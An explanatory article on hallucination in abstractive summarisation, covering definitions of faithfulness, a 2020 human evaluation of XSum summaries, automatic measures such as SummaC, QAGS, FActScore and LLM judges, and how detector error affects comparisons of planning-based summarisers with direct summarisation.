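# Faithfulness and hallucination in abstractive summarisation, and whether planning first reduces unsupported content

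## What counts as unsupported content in a summary?

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to shorten a document while keeping its main information. Language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually summarise in their own words, and their summaries sometimes contain claims that the document does not support, which researchers call hallucination. One proposed remedy is planning, in which the model first outlines the summary, often as a list of questions and answers, and then writes the summary from that outline. Whether planning reduces unsupported content depends partly on what counts as unsupported, which researchers do not entirely agree on.

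### Copying and rewriting

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary rewords the content. Human writers mix the two. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) collected 1.3 million summaries from 38 news publishers and found that the mix differed from publisher to publisher.

Abstractiveness is the degree to which a summary departs from the wording of its source. Grusky and colleagues measure the opposite quality with coverage and density. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that belong to fragments copied from the article, and density is the average length of the copied fragment to which each word belongs. A ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words has a coverage of (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7 and a density of (3² + 4²)/10 = 2.5. A simpler measure of abstractiveness is the proportion of summary words that never occur in the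 source. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, applied it to XSum, their dataset of 226,711 BBC articles paired with the one-sentence introductions that journalists wrote for them. About 36% of the words in those introductions do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for CNN summaries.

A summary that copies whole sentences from its source can hardly contain unsupported content, so a system can look very reliable simply by rewriting less. Copying single words does not give the same protection. Grusky and colleagues point out that a summary made mostly of an article's words can still convey ideas that the article does not contain if the words are in a new order.

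Abstractive systems work by conditional generation. The model takes a source d and writes a summary s one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. (The letters are those of Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, which proposed plans made of questions and answers.) At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and whatever it has written so far, and the next token comes from that distribution. The probability of the whole summary is the product of the steps:

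p(s | d) = p(s₁ | d) × p(s₂ | s₁, d) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, d)

This product does not measure whether the source supports the summary. A sentence can be probable because it resembles summaries in the training data, even if it makes a claim that is not in d.

### Support and truth

A summary is faithful, or factually consistent, if its source supports everything it says. This is a relation between two texts, and truth about the world does not enter into it. (Research on reasoning models uses "faithfulness" for a different idea, namely whether the reasoning that a model writes out reflects how it reached its answer.)

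An invented news item reads, "A strike over pay closed the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday. The tower reopened on Thursday morning." A summary of it might contain any of the following sentences.

| Summary sentence | Relation to the news item | Truth about the world |
|---|---|---|
| A pay dispute kept the Eiffel Tower closed throughout Wednesday. | Supported | True if the item is accurate |
| The Eiffel Tower reopened on Friday after a strike. | Contradicted | False if the item is accurate |
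| A strike closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889. | Opening year unconfirmed | True |
| A strike closed the Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1925. | Opening year unconfirmed | False |

The sentence about Wednesday is faithful because it follows from the item, even though the item never mentions that day. The Friday reopening is an intrinsic hallucination, meaning that it contradicts the source. Both opening years are extrinsic hallucinations, meaning that they can't be verified from the source. Many readers will know from elsewhere that 1889 is right and 1925 is wrong.

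A statement that contradicts the source can also be true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that says water is odourless is unfaithful to that passage, even though it is correct.

Entailment makes these distinctions more exact. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) bases its definitions on this relation. A source d supports a sentence x if it entails x (d ⊨ x), and contradicts x if it entails the negation of x (d ⊨ ¬x). If neither holds, the sentence is "Out-Dependent" when d and a body of world knowledge, E, together entail x, as with the year 1889, and "Fabricated" when they do not, as with 1925. E excludes knowledge of the language itself, which a reader needs to understand any source. In practice, researchers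 often use a trained classifier to estimate the probability of entailment.

Sentences are often too large for such a test. "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, reopened on Friday after a strike" makes at least three claims, and the news item supports the strike, contradicts the Friday reopening and does not mention 1889. An atomic claim is a minimal statement that one can check on its own. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), who call these atomic facts in *FActScore*, had people break biographies written by ChatGPT into them and check each against Wikipedia. Sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their score for a text is the share of its atomic facts that are supported. It weights every fact equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

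That score gives partial credit, whereas under the usual definition a single unsupported claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. People who label summaries do not always apply this strict rule, even where a benchmark assumes that they do. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence. They combined the judgments both by the strict rule and by averaging, then compared each result with the one label that a human had given the whole summary. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the strict rule gives 0 and the average gives 0.67. The average correlated better with the human labels for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five judges on the other two. Errors by the judges could explain the difference, because they hurt the strict rule more. But Zhang and colleagues also checked by hand a sample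 of summaries that humans had labelled faithful and in which all five models had flagged a sentence, and found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. A human label of "faithful" therefore sometimes means "mostly faithful", so a reported percentage of faithful summaries can be too high.

### The 2020 study of news summaries

The standard automatic score for summaries does not directly measure whether their content is supported. ROUGE, which *ROUGE* (2004) introduced, counts the words and word sequences that a machine summary shares with one or more human-written summaries, known as references. Suppose the reference for the news item above is "The Eiffel Tower reopened on Thursday after a strike over pay". A summary that changes only "Thursday" to "Friday" shares ten of the reference's eleven words, while the faithful sentence about Wednesday shares five.

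Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) showed how much this matters with a large human evaluation in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and took five summaries of each: the journalist's own sentence, which serves as the reference, and the output of four systems. Two of the systems used the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. One of these started its training on XSum from random settings, and the other started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of text. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They were told to disregard the summary's quality and mark every span that the article did not support as either intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common, so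 the count is conservative.

The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of unsupported content.

| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer, random start | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer, BERT start | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
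| Journalists (references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

By this count the journalists did no better than the systems, mostly because an XSum reference is the opening sentence of a news story and often contains details that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. But the journalists had far fewer intrinsic hallucinations, and that difference was statistically significant against every system. Maynez and colleagues used "intrinsic" for any misuse of material from the source, which is a little broader than the usage now common. For example, one system wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when the article had named Khan only as a candidate. They classed this as intrinsic because the terms came from the article, although the article did not confirm the claim. Recent work such as *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi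 and Sumyk, 2026) uses the word only for contradictions, and under that usage some of the intrinsic cases in the table might count as extrinsic.

In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and web search to check whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true, and few were. For the system that started from BERT, 7.8% of all summaries contained unsupported content but were true, which is about a tenth of its unfaithful summaries. For the copying network, the figure was 2.6% of all summaries. The researchers assumed that the journalists' reference summaries were true and did not check them. If they were right, the journalists were adding facts while the systems were mostly making errors, even though their totals in the table are similar.

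ROUGE correlated only weakly with human judgments of faithfulness, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.20 across individual summaries. The probability of entailment, as estimated by a trained classifier, had a moderate correlation of 0.43. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The copying network's summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and said he had been elected mayor, yet it scored 45.7 for shared words, well above that system's average of 30. ROUGE was of some use for comparing whole systems, since the system with the highest score also produced the most faithful summaries. But it measures agreement with the reference, and most XSum references include information that is not in the article. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) note in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that a summary's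 ROUGE score rises when it shares content with its reference, even if the source lacks that content.

All four systems are far weaker than current language models, so their failure rates are outdated. The finding about the references is less outdated because researchers still use XSum to test summarisers.

### Additions that a reader would accept

Some unsupported content does no harm. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) discusses an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker" and a summary that calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Neither the title nor the first name is in the article, and both help the reader. Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a stronger system than those in the 2020 study. The source supported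 67.7% of the items. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and the remaining 2% misused details from the article. About half of the added items were therefore true. The figure in the 2020 study was about a tenth, but the two are not directly comparable because that study counted whole summaries, which fail if they contain a single false detail.

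Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting additions that are true and improve the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus. One reasonable objection is that readers usually cannot tell which parts of a summary came from the document and which from the model's memory, which goes out of date. A model that supplied Juncker's title for an article from 2021 would have been wrong, because he left office in 2019. Another objection is that in a summary of a contract or a medical record, even a true addition misreports what the document contains.

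Annotators can disagree about whether a source supports a summary. One source that Ding and colleagues examined reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. The summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will find the sentence fully supported, whereas other readers will find no mention of the Masters in that passage. Ambiguous grammar can also divide annotators. Another summary stated that a factory had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which is accurate if 2007 is the date of the protests but unsupported if it is the date of the move. Some benchmarks now have separate labels for such cases, such as "benign" and "questionable" in FaithBench.

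How a study classifies these cases can change its result considerably. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences, including some by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025. About 6% of the GPT-5 sentences contradicted the source or had no support even from outside knowledge, and a further 16% needed outside knowledge or had more than one reading. A study that required unambiguous support from the source alone would count both groups as unsupported and report a rate of about 22%.

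## How do automatic measures decide whether a summary is supported?

Checking text by hand is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for human annotation, and estimated that annotating the 6,500 in their larger comparison would have cost $26,000. Researchers who compare many systems therefore rely mostly on automatic measures, which take a source and a summary and return a score or a label. Some estimate whether the source entails the summary, and some compare answers drawn from each text to the same questions. Others check the summary claim by claim, or have a language model grade it.

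One example can illustrate all of these measures. The source is the invented news item used above: "A strike over pay closed the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday. The tower reopened on Thursday morning." The summary is "A pay strike shut the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday. The tower reopened on Friday morning." Its only error is the day of the reopening. The model outputs for this example are also invented, but the arithmetic follows each measure's rules.

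### Entailment measures

Researchers train entailment classifiers on pairs of texts, mostly single sentences, with labels for entailment, contradiction or neither. Narayan and colleagues used such a classifier to measure the faithfulness of their planning models, with this formula:

F(s) = (1/n) Σ E(D, sᵢ)

The score F is the share of a summary's n sentences that pass an entailment test. For each sentence sᵢ, a classifier estimates E(D, sᵢ), the probability that the source D entails it. A probability above 0.5 counts as 1, and any other counts as 0. If the classifier gives the Tuesday sentence 0.98 and the Friday sentence 0.04, then F = (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

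Many sources are too long for the classifier. Narayan and colleagues split these into chunks, ran the classifier on each chunk, and kept the highest probability:

E(D, sᵢ) = maxⱼ E(Dⱼ, sᵢ)

Taking the maximum is reasonable when one passage contains all the support a sentence needs, but it fails when the support is spread out. Suppose the news item were so long that each of its two sentences fell into a different chunk, and that a summary said, "The Eiffel Tower reopened on Thursday after a strike over pay." The first chunk mentions only the strike and the second only the reopening, so the classifier might score them 0.10 and 0.35. The maximum, 0.35, is too low for the sentence to pass, although the two chunks together fully support it. This kind of error penalises summaries that combine information from distant parts of a document, as good summaries of long documents often must.

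Taking the maximum can also miss an error. If one chunk reports an announcement that the tower had reopened on Wednesday, and a later chunk says the announcement was wrong, a summary that repeats the announcement may still count as supported because the first chunk supports it.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) took the splitting further and compared every sentence of the summary with every sentence of the source, because classifiers trained on sentence pairs handle whole documents badly. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier given an entire document and a three-sentence summary produced a 0.91 probability of entailment, even though nothing in the document supported the third sentence. Comparing sentence by sentence exposed the problem. For the Eiffel Tower summary, the comparison gives a small table of probabilities.

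| Source sentence | Summary: shut on Tuesday | Summary: reopened on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Strike closed the tower on Tuesday | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Tower reopened on Thursday morning | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column and averages them, which gives (0.98 + 0.04)/2 = 0.51. Laban and colleagues labelled a whole summary as consistent or inconsistent by comparing this average with a cut-off chosen separately for each dataset, with no threshold for individual sentences. Averaging makes a single error hard to detect in a long summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the average is still 0.89.

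The other version of SummaC uses the whole column, because the highest value may be a mistake by the classifier. It sorts the probabilities in each column into 50 equal ranges and counts how many fall into each. A small trained component then turns the counts into a score for the sentence, and the summary's score is again the average of its sentence scores. Laban and colleagues trained this component on 10,000 artificial examples. This version was more accurate than the simpler one on their benchmark, but a low score is harder to trace to a particular source sentence. Both versions can misjudge a summary sentence that combines facts from several source sentences, since they compare it with one source sentence at a time. Blocks of two source sentences did about as well as single sentences.

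AlignScore, another entailment measure, uses larger pieces of the source and a more broadly trained classifier. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) explains that it splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences, finds the best-matching chunk for each sentence, and averages the results. Its classifier was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including ordinary entailment, question answering, paraphrasing and fact verification. The whole Eiffel Tower item fits into one chunk, so the sentence that combines the strike with the Thursday reopening should pass. In a long story, the facts a sentence combines can still be in different chunks.

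AlignScore can miss a small error in a name and penalise a harmless change to a number. When Wang, Kulkarni and Qi changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a sentence about Napoleon's wife, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. When they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft", which means the same thing, it fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They then trained a new classifier on cleaner data that included altered names and numbers, and it gave the misspelt name 0.44 and the reformatted number 0.86. Entailment classifiers also need testing on wrong dates, since a wrong date is another small change to an otherwise correct sentence.

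Entailment measures are fairly cheap. Laban and colleagues processed about 430 news articles a minute with SummaC on a single graphics processor.

### Question-answering measures

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turns this idea into a score. A program first picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, and a language model writes questions that lead to them. Another model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. The score is the average similarity between the two answers:

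QAGS(s) = (1/K) Σ F1(aₖ from the source, aₖ from the summary)

K is the number of questions, normally 20, and aₖ is the answer to the k-th question. F1 measures the word overlap between two answers and equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the first answer that also occur in the second, and R is the share of words in the second that also occur in the first. The table shows this calculation for five questions about the Eiffel Tower summary.

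| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shut the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday? | pay strike | strike over pay | 0.8 |
| What did a pay strike shut on Tuesday? | Eiffel Tower | Eiffel Tower | 1 |
| When did a pay strike shut the Eiffel Tower? | Tuesday | Tuesday | 1 |
| When did the tower reopen? | Friday morning | Thursday morning | 0.5 |
| What reopened on Friday morning? | tower | no answer | 0 |

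The average is 3.3/5 = 0.66. Word overlap makes the fourth question's score too high, because the two answers share the word "morning", and the first question's score too low, because of a harmless rewording. Unlike with a bare probability, a reader can see where the answers differ and so find the error.

Durmus, He and Diab (2020) proposed a similar measure, *FEQA*, in the same year. FEQA hides a phrase in the summary, has a model write a question to which that phrase is the answer, and then looks for the answer in the source. It treats the hidden phrase as the correct answer, so it doesn't need to answer the question from the summary as well. One of the faulty summaries that Durmus and colleagues collected shows why finding the answer in the source can be difficult. The source reported that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, had died a few weeks after turning 117. The summary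 said that she had died on March 5, 1898. A good answering model would find that she died shortly after her birthday, but a weaker one that searches for a date might return her date of birth, and FEQA would not detect the error.

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested the parts of such measures separately and combined the best ones into *QAFactEval*. They found that asking only about names was too narrow, because it gave about three answers per summary, while asking about noun phrases gave more than ten. They also replaced word overlap with a model trained on human judgments of whether two answers match. Such a model should recognise that "pay strike" matches "strike over pay" but "Friday" doesn't match "Thursday".

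The wording of the questions also affected the score. One summary correctly said that the former footballer Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. When asked "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", the answering model gave another reasonable answer from the source, that Townsend should not have been in the squad, and the summary scored 0.30 on that question. A longer, clumsier question that repeated more of the summary produced the answer "Townsend's call-up" and a score of 1.00.

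A question that has no answer in the source should score 0. If a summary adds that the tower opened in 1889, for example, the news item has no answer to "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" The last question in the table is harder to score because it contains the error. A model that has to give some answer might well reply "the tower", which matches the summary and would score 1, raising the average from 0.66 to 0.86. QAFactEval therefore separately checks whether the source contains an answer, and gives 0 if it doesn't. It also discards questions that the model can't answer from the summary, since these are probably badly written.

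This check also makes mistakes. Fabbri and colleagues give the example of an article about the band Twisted Sister and the faithful summary sentence "The band will perform two shows." The model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the score was 0. If it had been forced to answer, its answer would have been "Twisted Sister" and the score 0.80. Wang, Cho and Lewis examined 400 QAGS questions about XSum summaries by hand. For 32.5% of the questions, the model gave a wrong answer from the article even though the article might have contained the right one. For another 8%, the answers from the article and the summary were both correct but worded so differently that F1 did not count them as a match.

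QAGS misses some errors because none of its questions test them. Suppose the source says that a strike closed the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday, but the summary says, "A strike over pay nearly closed the Eiffel Tower on Tuesday." The summary's noun phrases lead to questions about what nearly closed the tower, what the strike nearly closed, and when. The source seems to provide the right answers (the strike, the tower and Tuesday), so the summary can score 1 despite the error. Wang, Cho and Lewis note that QAGS is especially effective at detecting wrong names and noun phrases, and suggest that a wider choice of answers might catch more kinds of error.

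Evaluations can also differ in what text they treat as the source. XSum reference summaries contain details that are missing from the articles, which made it hard for annotators to judge the summaries, so Wang, Cho and Lewis added the reference sentence back to the article before scoring. A detail found only in the reference would count as supported in their evaluation but as an extrinsic hallucination under the definition used by Maynez and colleagues.

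Running several models for each summary takes time. Laban and colleagues processed about 430 articles a minute with SummaC, but on the same hardware they processed 34 with FEQA and 23 with QuestEval, another question-answering measure.

### Checking claim by claim

FActScore, the share of a text's atomic claims that a source supports, takes two steps to compute. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source implementation, calls them atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. For a summary, the document takes the place that Wikipedia had for biographies:

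f(s) = (number of claims in s that D supports) / (number of claims in s)

A language model might split the Eiffel Tower summary into six claims:

- A strike shut the Eiffel Tower.
- The strike was about pay.
- The tower shut on Tuesday.
- The tower reopened.
- The reopening was on a Friday.
- The reopening was in the morning.

The news item supports every claim except the Friday one, so the score is 5/6, or 83%. If the model had kept "The tower reopened on Friday morning" as a single claim, the score would have been 3/4, or 75%. The summary and its error are the same in both cases, so scores are comparable only if the same method splits the summaries into claims.

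Min and colleagues assumed that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions suit encyclopaedia articles better than some of the documents people summarise. An interview or a story with several speakers, for example, may contradict itself. The checker may also need to read a lot of text to establish that something is missing. Of the 30 unsupported claims from a search-based system that Min and colleagues examined, ten clashed with a single Wikipedia sentence over particular words, such as a date. Seven required reading the whole page, often because the page omitted something it would have mentioned if it were true.

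The computation required grows with the number of claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that FActScore's biographies, which are 110 to 150 words long, each contain 26 to 41 atomic claims, so checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 separate checks. A summary with a single short source needs far fewer, but still at least one per claim.

The checker in *MiniCheck* avoids the splitting. It is a small language model, with 770 million parameters, that takes a document and a sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means the document supports everything in the sentence. For the Eiffel Tower summary, it should output "supported" for the first sentence and "unsupported" for the second.

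Its training data were designed to address facts spread over several sentences. The developers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write pairs of sentences that support a claim only when read together. Similarly, in the Eiffel Tower item, "The tower was closed on Wednesday" follows from the Tuesday closure and the Thursday reopening, but not from either alone. For each pair, GPT-4 then wrote one document that included both sentences and others that left one out. Because the same claim appeared with both kinds of document, the small model had to learn to combine sentences and to notice when one was missing. The developers made a second set of examples by removing sentences in a similar way from documents written by people. They combined the two sets, about 14,000 examples in total, with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The resulting checker was about as accurate as GPT-4 on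 their benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost.

A label for a whole sentence doesn't show how much of it is wrong. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a one-sentence summary of a conversation about airlines, which says that some airlines claim they cannot control the weather or labour problems, while experts disagree. The sentence contains four atomic claims, one of which is unsupported because the expert accepted weather as an excuse and rejected only labour problems. FActScore would give the sentence 75%, whereas MiniCheck's checker should label it unsupported. The label also does not distinguish contradictions from unconfirmed additions, because the developers merged the two categories. The checker processes one sentence at a time, so it might not identify what "it" refers to in "It reopened on Friday morning" unless another step first replaces the pronoun.

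FineSurE also works by sentence, but uses a large language model and asks for an explanation. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, gave GPT-4 a document and a summary and had it assign each sentence to one of nine categories, with a brief reason. Seven of the categories are particular kinds of error, such as a wrong entity or a wrong circumstance, one is for other errors and one is for no error. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences in the last category:

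Faithfulness = (sentences with no error) / (all sentences)

The Eiffel Tower summary has one such sentence out of two, so it scores 50%. It scored 83% by claims, so the same wrong day lowers the score three times as much when the unit is a sentence. This matters when comparing summarisers that write sentences of different lengths, because a longer sentence has more places for an error. The error categories are less reliable than the decision about whether there is an error. GPT-4 agreed with the human label for the type of error only 42% of the time.

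A summary can get a high faithfulness score by saying little. "A strike closed the Eiffel Tower" scores 100% by sentence or by claim, though it leaves out the reopening. Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore has this weakness. Song and colleagues added a score for completeness, the share of listed key facts that the summary includes. If the key facts are that a strike closed the tower, that it was about pay and that the tower reopened on Thursday, this short summary scores 33% for completeness. The longer summary scores 67%, because it gets the third fact wrong. A third score, conciseness, is the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact.

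Two results reported as FineSurE scores may not measure the same thing. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (Grenander, Varia and colleagues, 2025) uses FineSurE to evaluate planning, and describes it as aligning key facts from the generated and reference summaries and counting how many have support. That sounds closer to completeness than to the faithfulness formula above.

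### Language models as judges

The simplest approach is to give a language model the source, the summary and a rubric describing what to look for, and ask for a grade. G-Eval, a method from 2023, uses GPT-4 to rate each summary separately for faithfulness, coherence, relevance and fluency. For the Eiffel Tower summary, it might return a 3 out of 5 for faithfulness. Grading the whole summary takes less computation than checking each claim separately, and a model that reads the whole source can in principle combine facts from distant parts of it.

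The drawback, as Song and colleagues point out, is that one rating for the whole summary does not show how many sentences have problems or what the problems are. A 3 could mean one serious error or several small ones, and a judge that overlooked the date might give the same 3 for some other reason. Ratings can also change when the same model grades the same summary again. Song and colleagues ran G-Eval and FineSurE three times each and measured how well the runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on faithfulness was similar, at 0.91 for G-Eval and 0.92 for FineSurE, but agreement on conciseness was 0.76 for G-Eval and 0.91 for FineSurE.

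Both methods depend on the model that does the judging. Song and colleagues tried other models in FineSurE. Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, returned usable output for faithfulness only about half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4. Some failures were incomplete lists of sentences, and others were meaningless text.

FaithJudge gives the judge instructions and a varied set of hallucinations that people have annotated as examples. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) at the company Vectara describe it in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Vectara had ranked language models by how often they hallucinate since 2023, using a trained detector called HHEM, and the team built FaithJudge because existing detectors had limitations. They report that the examples substantially improved automatic evaluation, and they now use FaithJudge to rank models on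 summarisation, question answering and writing text from data. Examples could help with borderline cases, such as whether adding a person's title counts as an error, because they show what human annotators counted as errors. But people have to annotate the examples first, and the judge may be less reliable on kinds of error they do not cover.

Because the families miss different errors, some researchers combine them. Fabbri and colleagues joined QAFactEval to the trained version of SummaC, and after tuning on human labels, the combination was more accurate than either alone. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, used agreement between measures to train summarisers. They had a model write two similar summaries of each document and scored both with SummaC and with a measure of how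 similar the summary's sentences are in meaning to the source. If the same summary scored higher on both measures, they trained the model to favour it. Otherwise, they discarded the pair. They left out question-answering measures, partly because of the computation required. They evaluated the trained models with other measures, including AlignScore, since a model can learn to score well on the measures that selected its training data without becoming more faithful.

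## How far can the measures be trusted, and how often do current models fail?

Studies of planning usually rely on automatic measures to show whether it made summaries more faithful. Researchers test these measures against human labels, and the two often disagree on difficult summaries.

### Tests against human labels

In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) combined nine existing sets of human labels into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. They found that much of the recent improvement in automatic measures was on summaries by older systems. One likely reason is that older systems made cruder errors that are easier to detect, such as the invented "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith".

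The final version of FaithBench contains 750 summaries of 75 short passages, written by ten newer language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Because software can already find the obvious errors, Bao and colleagues looked for difficult cases. They ran five popular detectors on a larger collection and favoured passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Some passages are also deliberately confusing, such as those that combine information about two unrelated people in the same profession.

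Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspicious span and gave it one of three labels:

- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but one that a reader would accept because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it. Adding Juncker's title would probably belong here.
- **Questionable:** a case on which people may disagree, such as the ambiguous sentence about the factory and the protests in 2007.
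- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign. It either contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither in the passage nor true.

Each summary then received the worst label of any of its spans, with "questionable" ranking as worse than "benign". Across the ten models, 57% of the summaries contained something unwanted, rising to 67% when questionable content was included and 77% when benign content was also included. The choice of which labels to count also affects how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place when only unwanted content counted but fell to seventh when everything counted, because "benign" was the worst label for about a fifth of its summaries.

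The specialists often disagreed at first. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 when the specialists worked alone. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.75 for telling unwanted content from consistent summaries, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option. The passages were mostly between 106 and 380 words, so even careful readers of short texts miss errors that a colleague notices.

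Bao and colleagues then compared the detectors with these labels, counting a summary as hallucinated if it contained unwanted or questionable content. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of consistent summaries that it passes. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that flagged every summary would score 67%. Its balanced accuracy would be (100 + 0)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing.

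| Detector | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| RAGAS, which splits the summary up, with GPT-4o | 62.3 |
| o1-mini as judge of the whole summary | 61.2 |
| TruLens, which also splits the summary up | 61.1 |
| o3-mini as judge | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.2 |
| HHEM-2.1, Vectara's commercial detector | 55.3 |
| MiniCheck, best of three versions | 55.2 |
| AlignScore, larger version | 52.0 |

The two methods that split a summary into sentences or claims did five or six percentage points better than GPT-4o judging the whole summary. The reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, which work through a problem before answering, were also better judges than GPT-4o. But all four OpenAI judges did worse with a different prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o fell to 52.2%. Bao and colleagues suggest that the judges may hallucinate while reasoning, but the two prompts came from different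 projects, so other differences in wording could also be responsible.

These accuracies would probably be higher on ordinary summaries. Whenever the five detectors used to select the summaries disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, so the selection lowers their scores. AlignScore and MiniCheck were not among the five and still did poorly, which suggests that the summaries themselves are hard to judge. Bao and colleagues also grouped benign additions with consistent summaries, so a detector lost points for flagging a true but unsupported detail, even though the strict definition of faithfulness requires flagging it. Even on AggreFact and another benchmark, RAGTruth, they put the accuracy of current detectors below 80%.

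Most of the detectors' mistakes on FaithBench were unwanted hallucinations that they passed as consistent. For nine of the 13 detectors, these made up more than 70% of mistakes. MiniCheck's versions were more cautious, and 24% to 30% of their mistakes were false alarms about consistent summaries.

### Comparing planners with direct summarisation

An inaccurate detector can still be useful for comparing two systems. The natural comparison for a planner is a direct baseline, the same model summarising the source without a plan. Let r be the true share of a system's summaries that contain unsupported content, a the share of those that the detector flags, and b the share of faithful summaries that it flags by mistake. The detector then reports this rate:

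reported rate = a × r + b × (1 − r)

Suppose a measure flags a share a of unsupported content and a share b of supported content, and these shares are the same for both systems. The measured difference between the systems is then (a − b) times the true difference. Balanced accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so a − b equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At 62% balanced accuracy this factor is 0.24, so if a planner lowered the true rate of unsupported content by ten percentage points, the measured rate would fall by only 2.4 points. At 80% it would fall by six. A real improvement could therefore look small or go undetected, especially in an experiment with few summaries.

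If the detector does better than chance, and its rates of catching errors and of wrongly flagging correct sentences are the same for both systems, it will on average favour the system with less unsupported content. But planning can change how a summary is written, which may change either rate.

Copying is one such change, because all the measures easily mark a copied sentence as supported but sometimes fail a correct rewording, as AlignScore's trouble with a reformatted number showed. Suppose that a detector wrongly rejects one in ten reworded sentences and no copied ones, and that two systems never make an error. If one copies 20% of its sentences and the other 70%, they will score 92% and 97%, a five-point difference that comes entirely from the detector. People also find rewording harder to check. Bao and colleagues built a tool that highlighted passage sentences with a similar meaning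 for their annotators, because current models reword so much that searching for matching words was of limited use.

Copying also reduces real errors, so a higher score for a planner that copies more may partly reflect better faithfulness. But the same improvement might be possible without a plan, by telling the model to stay close to the source. A fair comparison would report coverage and density, or the share of words not in the source, for both systems.

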